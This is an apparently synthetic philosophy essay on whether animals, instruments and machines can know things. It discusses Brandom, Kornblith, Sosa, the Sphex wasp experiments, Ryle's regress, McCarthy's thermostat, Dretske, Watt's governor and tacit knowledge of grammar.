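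This is plausible if the boy picked up the sentence from a cartoon. But suppose he has seen the flames and is crying and dragging his mother towards the door. He still couldn't say what would count as evidence of a fire, yet it would be strange to deny that he knows something bad is happening in the kitchen. Brandom has a category for such cases. Animals without language have states that resemble beliefs, which he writes "belief\*", and when these are correct and come from a reliable process, we may call them "knowledge\*". He adds that knowledge\* shares with real knowledge just what the parrot shares with the human observer, namely the reliable response.

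That can't be all they have in common. The dog that mistakes a stranger for its owner then corrects itself, so its first response leads to others. Brandom counts practical consequences, such as keeping a box or running away from something, among what can follow from a classification. If it is enough that such consequences follow, the dog qualifies, and his distinction between people and animals fails.

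Brandom can keep the line by requiring that the classifier be *entitled* to draw the consequences. But he thinks entitlements exist only where people treat one another as entitled or not, and he says there were none before there were people. It follows that nobody knew anything until human beings began holding each other to account for what they said. An early hominid who led her children to a waterhole every evening for years would not have known where the water was. Most people would sooner give up the theory than accept that. Elsewhere, Brandom is milder and lets anyone who doesn't want to exclude animals and infants count mere labels as concepts, as long as they don't credit these labels with everything that full concepts make possible. This is fair for concepts, but it doesn't settle what to say about the boy, since knowledge requires belief and his beliefs are what is in question.

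Real parrots can do more than the one in the example. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with an African grey parrot called Alex, and reported that he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours and five shapes. When she showed him an object, he could name its colour or its shape, depending on which she asked for. "Red" and "green" were therefore rival answers to the same question for him, which is at least a step towards treating them as incompatible. Alex wouldn't satisfy Brandom, because Alex never defended an answer or asked anybody else to. But Brandom's parrot lacks these abilities only because Brandom described it that way, so the example doesn't show that no parrot ever gets further than iron does.

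### Knowledge without reasons

Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers like Sellars and Brandom are wrong to focus on our concept of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), he argues that knowledge is a natural kind, as gold is, and that we should find out what it is by examining instances of it. Scientists who study animal behaviour already do this. When a predator comes near a piping plover's nest, for example, the bird may flutter away along the ground as if its wing were broken. It watches the predator and changes its behaviour if the predator isn't following. Biologists can hardly explain this without assuming that the plover has information about where the predator is.

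A false belief can explain one bird's behaviour as well as a true one, but to explain why plovers can form such beliefs at all, we have to mention that the beliefs are usually true. A capacity that kept getting predators' locations wrong would not have helped the birds survive. Kornblith concludes that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable capacity that suits the animal to its environment, and that knowing does not require reasons. He also thinks people overrate giving reasons, because we often make up reasons for a choice afterwards and sincerely believe them.

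This gives a reason to exclude the thermometer without just repeating that it has no beliefs, and the same reason seemed to separate the tree from the sieve. The plover loses its eggs if it is wrong about the predator, while a wrong reading does the thermometer no harm. One could object that accurate thermometers also "survive", because shops stop stocking inaccurate ones, but they do so by serving the needs of their buyers.

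Brandom could accept all the biology and still say that the plover has only knowledge\*. Biologists may be using "know" as loosely as everybody else. Kornblith seems to be right, at least about perception. The woman at the window and a dog beside her detect the rain in much the same way, and her ability to defend her belief an hour later doesn't change how she got it. Brandom would reply that her reasoning is what makes her state a belief about *rain* in the first place. Their underlying disagreement is about whether an animal's states can be about rain without reasoning, and the examples of the plover and the parrot don't settle it.

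Ernest Sosa's theory accommodates both sides by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, can be skilful, and can hit the target *because* it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, it hits the target but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief animal knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to grasp competently that her belief is competent. The dog has only animal knowledge that it is raining, while the woman may have both kinds. Brandom's pottery expert has animal knowledge before she gets out her microscope. Truetemp is harder to classify, because it isn't clear whether the competence belongs to him or to his surgeon.

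Sosa's distinction helps more with dogs than with instruments. In *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991), he allowed that even a supermarket door in some sense "knows" when somebody approaches, and he ranked this "servo-mechanic" knowledge below animal knowledge. But that ranking doesn't explain how the door differs from a very simple animal.

### The wasp and the cricket

Flexibility may be the difference. An animal can learn, or try something else when its first attempt fails, whereas a door does the same thing every time. Brandom notes that some philosophers who explain representation in terms of information exclude the iron by counting only systems that could have learned to group things differently. He doesn't think this works, because a learned label is still only a label. But if the aim is to separate simple animals from instruments, flexibility seems more promising than reasons. For decades,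 the standard example of an inflexible animal was a digger wasp called *Sphex*.

The version of the wasp story that philosophers know comes from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look around again. According to Wooldridge, one experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether we might be sphexish ourselves.

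*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and he got similar results from other wasps in her colony. He then tried another colony of the same species some distance away. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, the first wasp there dragged it straight into the burrow, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. The next day, elsewhere, he found wasps that never did this. He decided that the wasps that never changed their behaviour were the normal ones, which suited his view that God had permanently fixed each species' instincts.

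The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a related species. Their wasp pulled her grasshopper straight in after four removals on each of two days, and after seven on the last day. The book Wooldridge seems to have used, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

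Jane Brockmann published the most thorough version of the experiment in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to fifteen different places around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. So *Sphex* does sometimes get stuck in the loop, but not always. Repeating the visit isn't necessarily stupid, either. Prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to this. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of another genus, *Ammophila*, also use the visit to turn round, so they have to learn a new way to turn if they skip it.

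The cricket test was also narrow. Around 1940 Gerard Baerends studied an *Ammophila* species that looks after several nests at once. A wasp visits a nest without bringing food, then supplies it with more or fewer caterpillars over the rest of that day and sometimes the next. Baerends showed that these visits were inspections by replacing real nests with plaster ones and changing their contents. The amount of food the wasp later brought depended on what she had found. Yet when he moved her caterpillar at the entrance, the same species could repeat its routine up to twenty times. A wasp can therefore be very rigid at the entrance to her burrow and quite flexible about how much food she brings her young.

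Flexibility is a poor criterion on its own, because it comes in degrees and the result depends on which part of an animal's behaviour we test. People can be rigid too. A man who has moved house may drive to his old address after work by mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't know where he lives.

Keijzer suggests that the story was so convincing because the wasp seems to turn from an agent into a machine when the experimenter takes control of her. Similarly, in one experiment, people who watched moving shapes stopped seeing them as alive once they could start the display themselves. If Keijzer is right, we learn more from the story about when people stop seeing a mind than about what wasps know.

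The wasp inspections that Baerends studied are better evidence on that question. If an experimenter took food out of the nest just after the wasp had inspected it, the wasp would go on supplying it according to what she had found earlier. A thermometer can also be out of date if somebody reads it before the mercury has settled. But then the person reading it gets the temperature wrong, whereas the wasp herself brings too few caterpillars, and her own larva may starve.

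## The clock, the thermostat and the steam-engine governor: skill, mechanism and representation

A good clock keeps time better than any person could. If knowing how to do something just means being able to do it well, then a clock knows how to keep time. Ryle (1949) rejects this view in *The Concept of Mind*. He writes that people who know how to fish or argue tend to do it well, but a well-regulated clock also keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without mistakes. We don't call either of them intelligent, he says, because we reserve that word for the people responsible for what the clock and the seal do.

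### Satisfying a standard and applying it

Ryle holds that a clock satisfies a standard, while an intelligent person *applies* one. A clock that loses five minutes a day will keep losing them until someone adjusts it. An intelligent person is ready to notice and correct her lapses, improve on her successes and learn from what others do.

A single performance can't show whether somebody is applying a standard. A boy who has never heard of the rules of chess may happen to make a legal move with his knight, and the movement of his hand may look just like a trained player's. Once he has learned the game, he avoids illegal moves and protests when his opponent makes one. He may have learned it by seeing which moves other players let him make, without ever hearing a rule. Ryle says the boy knows how to play even if he can't state the rules, and that being able to recite them wouldn't be enough.

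To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill, we watch his next few shots, see whether he allows for the wind, and listen to the advice he gives the man beside him. For Ryle, know-how is a disposition, a fact about what someone can and would do, rather than a hidden event in the head. A disposition can exist without being exercised, as glass is brittle even if nothing ever strikes it. Unlike brittleness, which shows only in breaking, marksmanship shows in indefinitely many ways.

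Ryle also contrasts skills with habits. Drill produces habits, in which each performance is a copy of the one before. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the motions until he can do them without thinking. Training produces skills, in which each performance is affected by how earlier ones went. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold and is still learning how to walk there as he goes.

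In *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) argue that skills and habits differ in category, so a habit can't become a skill by getting more complicated. They illustrate the difference with two of Ryle's later examples. When we say that a bird flying south is migrating, or that a soldier is obediently fixing his bayonet, we explain the behaviour by a disposition, without adding a second, hidden event. But only the description of the soldier implies that he has learned something.

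Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle's contrast between skill and habit confuses two uses of the word "automatically", and that the contrast disappears once we separate them. The word can explain a mistake, as with William James's example of a man who goes upstairs to dress for dinner, absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. It can also describe doing something well without having to attend to it, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Hertzberg seems right about the word. But as Bäckström and Gustafsson point out, Ryle allowed that a tennis player can move without hesitation and still be thinking what he is doing. We can therefore drop the word and keep the difference between performances that change with experience and those that don't.

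By that test, the seal should not be grouped with the clock. The ball on its nose tips differently each time, so the seal can't succeed by copying its last performance, and it presumably got better with practice. The clock does fail the test, though some clocks come closer to Ryle's description than he could have expected. A radio-controlled clock compares its time with a signal from a transmitter and resets itself. It detects and corrects its lapses but doesn't improve with practice, since it drifts by just as much the next day.

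### The regress

It is tempting to say that the boy differs from the clock because he thinks of the rule before he moves. Ryle calls this general idea the "intellectualist legend", and his main argument against it is a regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule and then follows it.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly. A man on a riverbank who sees someone drowning and calls to mind a recipe has considered a rule, but a useless one.
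3. So the act is intelligent only if the agent considered the rule intelligently.
4. By the original supposition, he did that only if he first considered a rule about which rules to consider, and he must have considered that one intelligently too, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could ever get started on such a series. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, compares the legend to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it and nobody has any to lend. He also argues in the other direction, from the rule to the act. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart and still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would leave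 him with the same problem.

Hertzberg gives the example of assembling a flat-pack bed. The instructions help only someone who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. Instructions for using screwdrivers would help only someone who could follow them, so at some point a person must simply be able to do things without instructions.

If the regress argument works, people must have some know-how without inner instructions, so the clock's lack of them is not what disqualifies it from having know-how.

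### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that know-how is nevertheless a species of propositional knowledge. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding, *w*, such that

1. she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle;
2. she thinks of *w* "under a practical mode of presentation".

The second condition excludes the learner at the swimming pool, who meets the first but still can't swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives a similar example from football, in which someone knows that you score by kicking the ball in a certain way but doesn't know how to score.

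To show that the way we think of a fact can matter this much, Stanley and Williamson describe a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees somebody whose trousers are on fire. He knows that *that man's* trousers are on fire but doesn't reach for water until he realises that the man is himself. The comparison makes the idea less strange, but it doesn't explain what the practical way of thinking is. If the only sign of it is that the person can swim, it adds nothing to Ryle's account. Glick argues in *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) that appealing to this way of thinking cannot solve the problem of the learner.

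Their answer to the regress is better. They deny that acting on knowledge requires a separate act of considering it. As the philosopher Carl Ginet had noticed, a woman leaving a room exercises her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, and she does so without putting that proposition to herself. Since there is no earlier act, the question of whether she performed it intelligently doesn't arise, and the regress never starts.

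Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, thinks this misses Ryle's target, which was any view on which a bodily movement is neither stupid nor clever in itself and gets its intelligence from an inner cause. Replacing an inner act with an inner state of knowledge still makes an inner cause the source of the intelligence. Julia Tanney makes a related complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. The woman at the door knows thousands of facts, and something has to select the one about the knob at the right moment. Tanney asks what the state of knowledge is for if a mechanism does this without any intelligence.

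Stanley and Williamson seem to escape the regress as Ryle set it out, but Tanney's question is hard for them. If an unthinking mechanism can select the right piece of knowledge, it isn't obvious why it couldn't select the right movement directly. They could answer that the knowledge explains more than the movement alone, since the same woman can also tell a visitor how to open the door. That answer works for opening doors, but much less well for balancing on a bicycle.

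They also argue against treating know-how as ability. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, yet she may still know how to. Hertzberg replies that this argument depends on a peculiarity of English. In German or Swedish, one would use different expressions to say that she knows how one plays the piano and that she is not able to play, so no puzzle would arise.

Neither side has to credit the clock with knowledge. The intellectualist holds that the clock doesn't know how to keep time because it knows no facts. Stanley and Williamson also point out that Hannah digests her food without knowing how to digest it, because she doesn't digest intentionally. If they are right, something can be able to do a thing without knowing how to do it. Collins said nearly the opposite when he credited sieves with "knowledge".

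The two sides disagree more sharply about dogs. An intellectualist has to say either that a puppy that sits on command knows a fact about sitting or that it doesn't know how to sit. Tanney says that her puppy, Rasteau, knows how to sit when told and knows that he should. In plain English, she argues, these amount to the same thing, so nobody would credit him with grasping a proposition on that basis. But an intellectualist can accept that Rasteau knows that he should sit, and then ask why this isn't propositional knowledge.

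On Ryle's view, we would instead ask how Rasteau behaves when something goes wrong and whether he gets better at it. We could ask the same about a machine, and Ryle would have little excuse for ignoring the result, because his tests rely on observable behaviour. An intellectualist would ask whether the machine has beliefs.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat has beliefs. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes one that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any opinion about who won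 the battle of Waterloo, or any beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy admits that he says this "partly as a provocation", and that nobody needs beliefs to understand how a thermostat works. But he holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to predict or repair the machine. His example is his own house, which was once too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or perhaps the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. In fact neither was mistaken. The controller had been trying to stop the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Describing the possible faults in terms of beliefs was enough to tell them apart.

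He even says that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because thinking of it this way would help the person repairing it. That might justify a way of talking, but it has no obvious bearing on what the thermostat knows.

Dennett's intentional stance has a similar purpose. *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance we use the laws of nature, and from the design stance we assume the thing will do what its maker built it to do. From the intentional stance we work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance is the only practical one to take when playing against a chess computer, since nobody can calculate its next move from its circuits.

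The stance risks applying to too many things. Dennett suggested to his audience that the lectern in front of them believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but he excludes the lectern because we already knew that. A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate for belief. Dennett notes that with different attachments the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat or rooms. If we gave it more sensors and more ways of acting, its inner states would fit fewer and fewer situations, until it became natural to say that they represented this particular house. He thinks there is no particular moment at which real belief would begin.

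John Searle thought that attributing beliefs to a thermostat confused a way of speaking with a fact. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle says he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and admired his courage in answering. Searle's objection, which he set out most fully in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), is that the thermostat only behaves *as if* it had beliefs. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route. If such behaviour were enough for having a mind, everything would have one, and we could no longer distinguish things with minds from things without them.

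Dennett can answer that the water, like the lectern, fails his test because physics predicts its behaviour just as easily. Still, Searle is right that being useful to an observer is different from being true. An alien who could calculate every movement of a woman's body from physics would not need to attribute beliefs to her, but she would still have them. Dennett says the alien would be missing a real pattern in her behaviour. That is probably true, but in that case what matters is the pattern, not its usefulness. Searle has less to say about what makes a belief real. He ties it to consciousness and the biology of the brain, and anyone who isn't sure that belief requires consciousness will want another answer.

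### Dretske and the reason for the wiring

Fred Dretske offered one in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He accepted that the world is full of inner states that indicate things. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and closes a switch. The strip's shape indicates the temperature and also turns on the heating. Dretske asked whether it turns on the heating *because* of what it indicates.

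What a thing means is often irrelevant to what it does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the glass would have broken even if her words had meant nothing. The meaning of a belief might be just as irrelevant, if only the belief's electrical and chemical properties moved the muscles. Dretske therefore separates two questions about the thermostat. The first is why the heating came on just now, and the answer is that the room cooled and the strip bent. The second is why the bending of the strip turns on the heating and not the radio, and the answer is that somebody connected them. He calls the cooling a triggering cause and the connecting a structuring cause, and he thinks that meaning affects behaviour as a structuring cause.

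The electrician connected the strip to the furnace because its shape indicates the temperature. Meaning is therefore part of the explanation, but only through the electrician, who knew what the strip indicated and wanted a warm house.

Dretske's example of a system that nobody wired is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers turn from red to white in midsummer, when hummingbirds leave and the moths that pollinate it instead prefer white. Some state inside the plant indicates the season and sets off the change. Natural selection favoured ancestors in which that state was connected to flower colour, so in a sense its function is to indicate the season. Dretske nevertheless denies that this explains why an individual plant is wired as it is. The plant inherited its wiring and would have had it even if the state had stopped indicating anything during the plant's lifetime. In a comparison he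 borrows from Elliott Sober, a school admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can.

An animal that learns is different. In a 1999 paper, Dretske describes a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and then avoids such butterflies. Before the meal, a state in the bird's brain already indicated that a butterfly with this appearance was in front of it. After the meal, that state makes the bird turn away. The brain rewired itself because of what the state indicated, since a state that occurred at random wouldn't have been correlated with getting sick. On Dretske's theory, this is what it takes for an inner state's meaning to explain an animal's behavior. The state now has the function of indicating poisonous butterflies, and it can do this incorrectly. If the bird refuses a harmless viceroy,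 which looks much like a monarch, it misses a meal because it has misrepresented the butterfly as poisonous.

This answers Searle without mentioning consciousness, and it explains why learning kept coming up as a possible difference between animals and instruments. But much of what animals do is innate, and Dretske has to say that in these cases the content of an animal's inner states explains nothing about why that animal behaves as it does. Ruth Millikan, whose theory is otherwise close to his, thinks a history of selection is enough for representation. Sober's comparison is also less convincing than it looks, because selection helps build the wiring that later individuals inherit, over many generations, as well as admitting and excluding finished individuals.

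Another objection is that Dretske's account makes belief depend on history. A perfect copy of the bird, put together by accident this morning, would turn away from monarchs in the same way, yet no state in its brain would have been recruited for anything. Dretske accepted that such a copy would not be acting on a belief. Most people find that hard to accept, though it is less odd given that he was explaining how the bird came to be wired as it is, and the copy got the same wiring in a different way.

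Thermostats that learn pose a more practical difficulty for Dretske's theory. Some models record when people turn the heating up and down, and after a week or two they follow the household's routine. A state inside such a thermostat that indicates early morning has come to control the heating because of what it indicates, without an electrician wiring it to do so. Taken literally, Dretske's theory seems to imply that the thermostat has a simple belief. He could reply that the designer chose what would count as success for the thermostat, whereas the bird learned to avoid monarchs because eating one made it sick. This is a good reply, but it makes belief depend less on learning itself than on whose needs the learning serves.

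### Watt's governor

McCarthy and Dretske disagree about whose purposes matter, but both assume that a device controls something by means of a state that represents it. The philosopher Tim van Gelder denied this in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using the example of the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine.

A cotton mill needs its steam engine to run at a steady speed, but the engine speeds up when the fire burns hotter or when someone disconnects a machine it drives. Van Gelder first imagines how a programmer would solve this. A device would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the throttle valve, move it, and start again. The device would need symbols for the actual and desired speeds, and rules for working with them.

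Watt's device has a vertical spindle that the engine turns. Two arms hang from the spindle on hinges, with a metal ball at the end of each. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms begins to close the steam valve. Less steam gets through, the engine slows, the arms sink and the valve opens again. The engine settles close to one speed without anything being measured or calculated.

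Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning. ω is the speed of the engine and n is a constant for the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. This speed is squared, so doubling it quadruples the effect. The second term is the pull of gravity, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms. The same term describes the pull that brings a pendulum back down. The last term is friction in the hinges, and r is its strength. Friction opposes any movement of the arms, and without it they would keep swinging past the angle where they should settle.

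When the arms are steady, their speed and acceleration are both zero. The friction term vanishes and the outward effect exactly balances gravity, which gives

cos θ = g / (l (nω)²)

If a governor's arms are 30 centimetres long, they settle at about 34 degrees from the vertical when the spindle turns 60 times a minute. At 70 turns a minute they rise to about 53 degrees, so a small change in speed moves the valve a long way.

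The equation treats ω as fixed, as if the arms were disconnected from the valve. In a working engine, the speed also depends on the valve, and therefore on the arms. Van Gelder adds a second equation for this, but only sketches it because its details depend on the engine. At every moment, the angle of the arms affects how the engine's speed is changing, and the speed affects how the angle is changing.

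Van Gelder thinks the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. One can explain the whole device with equations, without calling anything in it a representation. The angle is correlated with the speed, but many things are correlated without one representing the other, and here the two match exactly only when the arms have settled. Most importantly, he thinks representation is too simple a relation to describe two quantities that continuously affect each other. He suggests that if something as effective as a governor can work without representations, perhaps minds can too.

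William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the flywheel, and Tonneau treats this as the standard defence of the representational view. Bechtel argues that Watt added the arms because the valve can't respond to the speed of a wheel directly. The arms turn that speed into an angle, which a linkage can use to open and close the valve. So the angle stands in for the speed, and the valve uses it. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's governor example admits that Bechtel may be right about it.

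Bechtel has the stronger argument, at least for a modest notion of representation. One thing can represent another even while the two continuously affect each other. A helmsman constantly watches the compass and turns the wheel, and each affects the other, but the compass still represents the ship's heading. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) likewise criticizes opponents of representation for relying too heavily on intuitions about very simple devices. It offers instead the example of the MONIAC, a computer that modelled a national economy by pumping water between tanks. The MONIAC operated as continuously as the governor, and its water plainly represented money.

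The angle of the arms can also be wrong. If the belt that drives the spindle snaps, the arms drop as they would if the engine had nearly stopped. The valve opens fully, and the engine races until somebody shuts off the steam or something breaks. We would naturally say that the arms showed a low speed when the speed was high. But Watt chose the arms for what they indicate, as the electrician chose the strip, so on Dretske's theory their meaning explains Watt's design and gives the governor no reasons of its own.

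### Know-how without representation

Bechtel and van Gelder disagree about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, but they can agree that no part of the governor represents the *rule* that the valve should close when the engine runs fast. Nor does any part represent the desired speed, which results from the length of the arms and the way Watt connected them to the valve. The programmer's device would represent both. Ryle's regress was about rules. He said it must be possible for a performance to keep to a standard without consulting one, and the governor is a working example.

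The governor is also harder for Ryle to dismiss than the clock. He says that a skilled person regulates her actions and is not merely well regulated, and that she detects and corrects lapses. Regulating and correcting lapses is all a governor does, but it can't correct its own way of correcting. If the linkage is badly adjusted, the valve closes too far, the engine slows too much, and the valve then opens too far. The engine keeps speeding up and slowing down, which engineers call hunting, until someone adjusts the linkage. A boy working the valve by hand might make the same mistake on his first morning, but he would soon learn to ease off. By the end of the week he would know how to keep an engine steady, even if he couldn't say how.

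The boy needs no rule for this, so know-how without represented rules is possible, and it is probably common unless intellectualists can explain the practical way of thinking they appeal to. It is much less clear that he could manage without representing anything. He has to learn from what the engine does after he moves the valve, and if Dretske is right, such learning gives inner states the function of indicating things like the engine's speed. Something in the boy must have changed, because he can do more on Friday than he could on Monday with the same valve and engine. This answers the Rylean objection that we have only described what he can do and then invented something inside him to explain it. To show that know-how needs no representation at all, one would have to find a learner that improves without its inner states gaining such a function, and Watt's governor is not an example because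 it never learns.

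## The speaker who cannot state the grammar: tacit knowledge as inner structure

English speakers understand that John does the pleasing in "John is eager to please" and that somebody else pleases him in "John is easy to please." Hardly any of them could state the grammatical rule behind this difference. Noam Chomsky, the linguist who made these examples famous, claimed in the 1960s that speakers know such rules anyway.

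The boy at the steam valve could learn to keep an engine steady without a rule, but speech seems to need more. People constantly understand sentences they have never met before, so they can't have learned each one separately. A limited stock of words and rules would explain this. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains, linguists state these rules in technical concepts that most speakers don't have, which makes it hard to say that speakers know them. Speaking as the rules require doesn't show that people know them either, just as we don't conclude that a cyclist knows the formula for her turn because her steering agrees with it.

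### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) says that a rule *fits* someone's behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly. It *guides* the behaviour only if the person knows the rule, can state it, and acts as she does because of it. Kepler's laws, for example, fit a planet's motion but don't guide it.

Quine imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one in the old Latin style and one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits the speech of every boy and every native speaker, but guides only the boys who learned it.

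Chomsky needs something between fitting and guiding, a rule that guides a speaker who can't state it. He has to say that two grammars can allow the same sentences even if only one of them is in a speaker's mind. Quine asks what evidence could decide between them. The speaker's judgements about which sentences are correct can't, because they fit both grammars equally well. Asking her directly doesn't work either. Suppose one grammar divides "Bill saw Mary" into "Bill" and "saw Mary", and the other into "Bill saw" and "Mary". If we ask her which division is real, we don't understand our own question until we know what would make a division real.

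Quine suggested looking for evidence in which transformations of sentences speakers are willing to make. English speakers say "Bill saw Mary, and so did Tom", where "so did" stands in for "saw Mary", but they have no equally short way to replace "Bill saw". This is some evidence for dividing the sentence into "Bill" and "saw Mary", though a defender of the other grammar could add a rule to cover it. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered Quine, but argues that the answer was inadequate. Quine's demand for evidence was reasonable in any case.

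In 1968, Jerry Fodor had proposed inferring what a person tacitly knows from the best machine simulation of her behavior. If the best simulation of a woman snapping her fingers works through a list of instructions, he argued, then she tacitly knows the same instructions, because like effects have like causes. But a machine built on the Latin grammar and a machine built on Jespersen's could produce the same sentences. Unless something other than their output makes one of them the better simulation, Fodor's inference would imply that a speaker tacitly knows both grammars. To find out how she produces the sentences, we need evidence beyond the sentences themselves.

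### A hundred sentences

Gareth Evans described such evidence in 1981, using a language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence is one predicate followed by one name, so there are a hundred sentences. For example, *Fa* means that John is bald, *Ga* that John is happy, and *Fb* that Harry is bald.

One theory of this language simply lists the meanings. It has a hundred axioms, or basic statements, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald", and none of them has anything to do with the others. A compositional theory has twenty-one axioms:

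1. ten for the names, such as "*a* stands for John";
2. ten for the predicates, such as "*F* applies to a thing if and only if it is bald";
3. one rule of combination, which makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name stands for.

By the rule, *Fa* is true if and only if *F* applies to what *a* stands for. The name stands for John, and the predicate applies to whatever is bald, so *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The same three steps give the other ninety-nine meanings. Both theories therefore fit every speaker of the language perfectly. (If the language had a word for "and", there would be no end to its sentences and nobody could finish the list. Evans kept it small so that the list would be a serious competitor.)

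Suppose a learner has heard *F* with all ten names and *a* with all ten predicates. That makes nineteen sentences, because *Fa* occurs in both sets. If she stores sentences one by one, she understands only those nineteen, but if she understands each word separately, she understands all hundred, including the eighty-one she has never heard.

Forgetting provides a similar test. A speaker who stores sentences one by one could lose *Fa* and keep the rest. But if a speaker has one state for the name *a* and a stroke destroys it, she will lose all ten sentences containing *a*, and nineteen sentences if she loses *F* as well. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation of this pattern, because if ten of the hundred sentences were lost at random, the probability that all ten would contain the same name is about 1 in 1.7 trillion.

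Evans therefore held that to know a theory of meaning tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. By dispositions he meant real inner states that cause the speaker's judgements, not just a summary of what she would say. He thought a good enough account of her brain would decide between the theories. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, thinks Evans had this the wrong way round, since the evidence from learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accepted. That seems right, because a scientist who found a hundred separate states in the brain of someone who forgot sentences ten at a time would suspect that he had counted the wrong things.

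### The mirror constraint

The pattern of a speaker's losses can still mislead us about what she stores. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in 1987, imagined a speaker who stores a hundred separate sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all ten sentences containing one name, just as if she had lost a single state for that name. But she has no such state, and the cells fail together because they share a nutrient supply, not because of what they store.

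Davies's remedy was to look at how speakers revise what they think. Suppose a speaker has always taken *a* to stand for John, and discovers from one sentence that it stands for his brother Jack. If she has one state for the name, she will now take all ten *a* sentences to be about Jack, while a speaker with the grid will change one cell and still take the other nine to be about John.

On the account that Heal (1994) sets out in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, a person tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate inner element for each of its statements, each element helps cause her explicit conclusions, and the causal structure of these elements mirrors the logical structure of the theory. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint. If five conclusions follow from one axiom, one inner element must help produce all five, and the conclusions should appear, disappear and change together.

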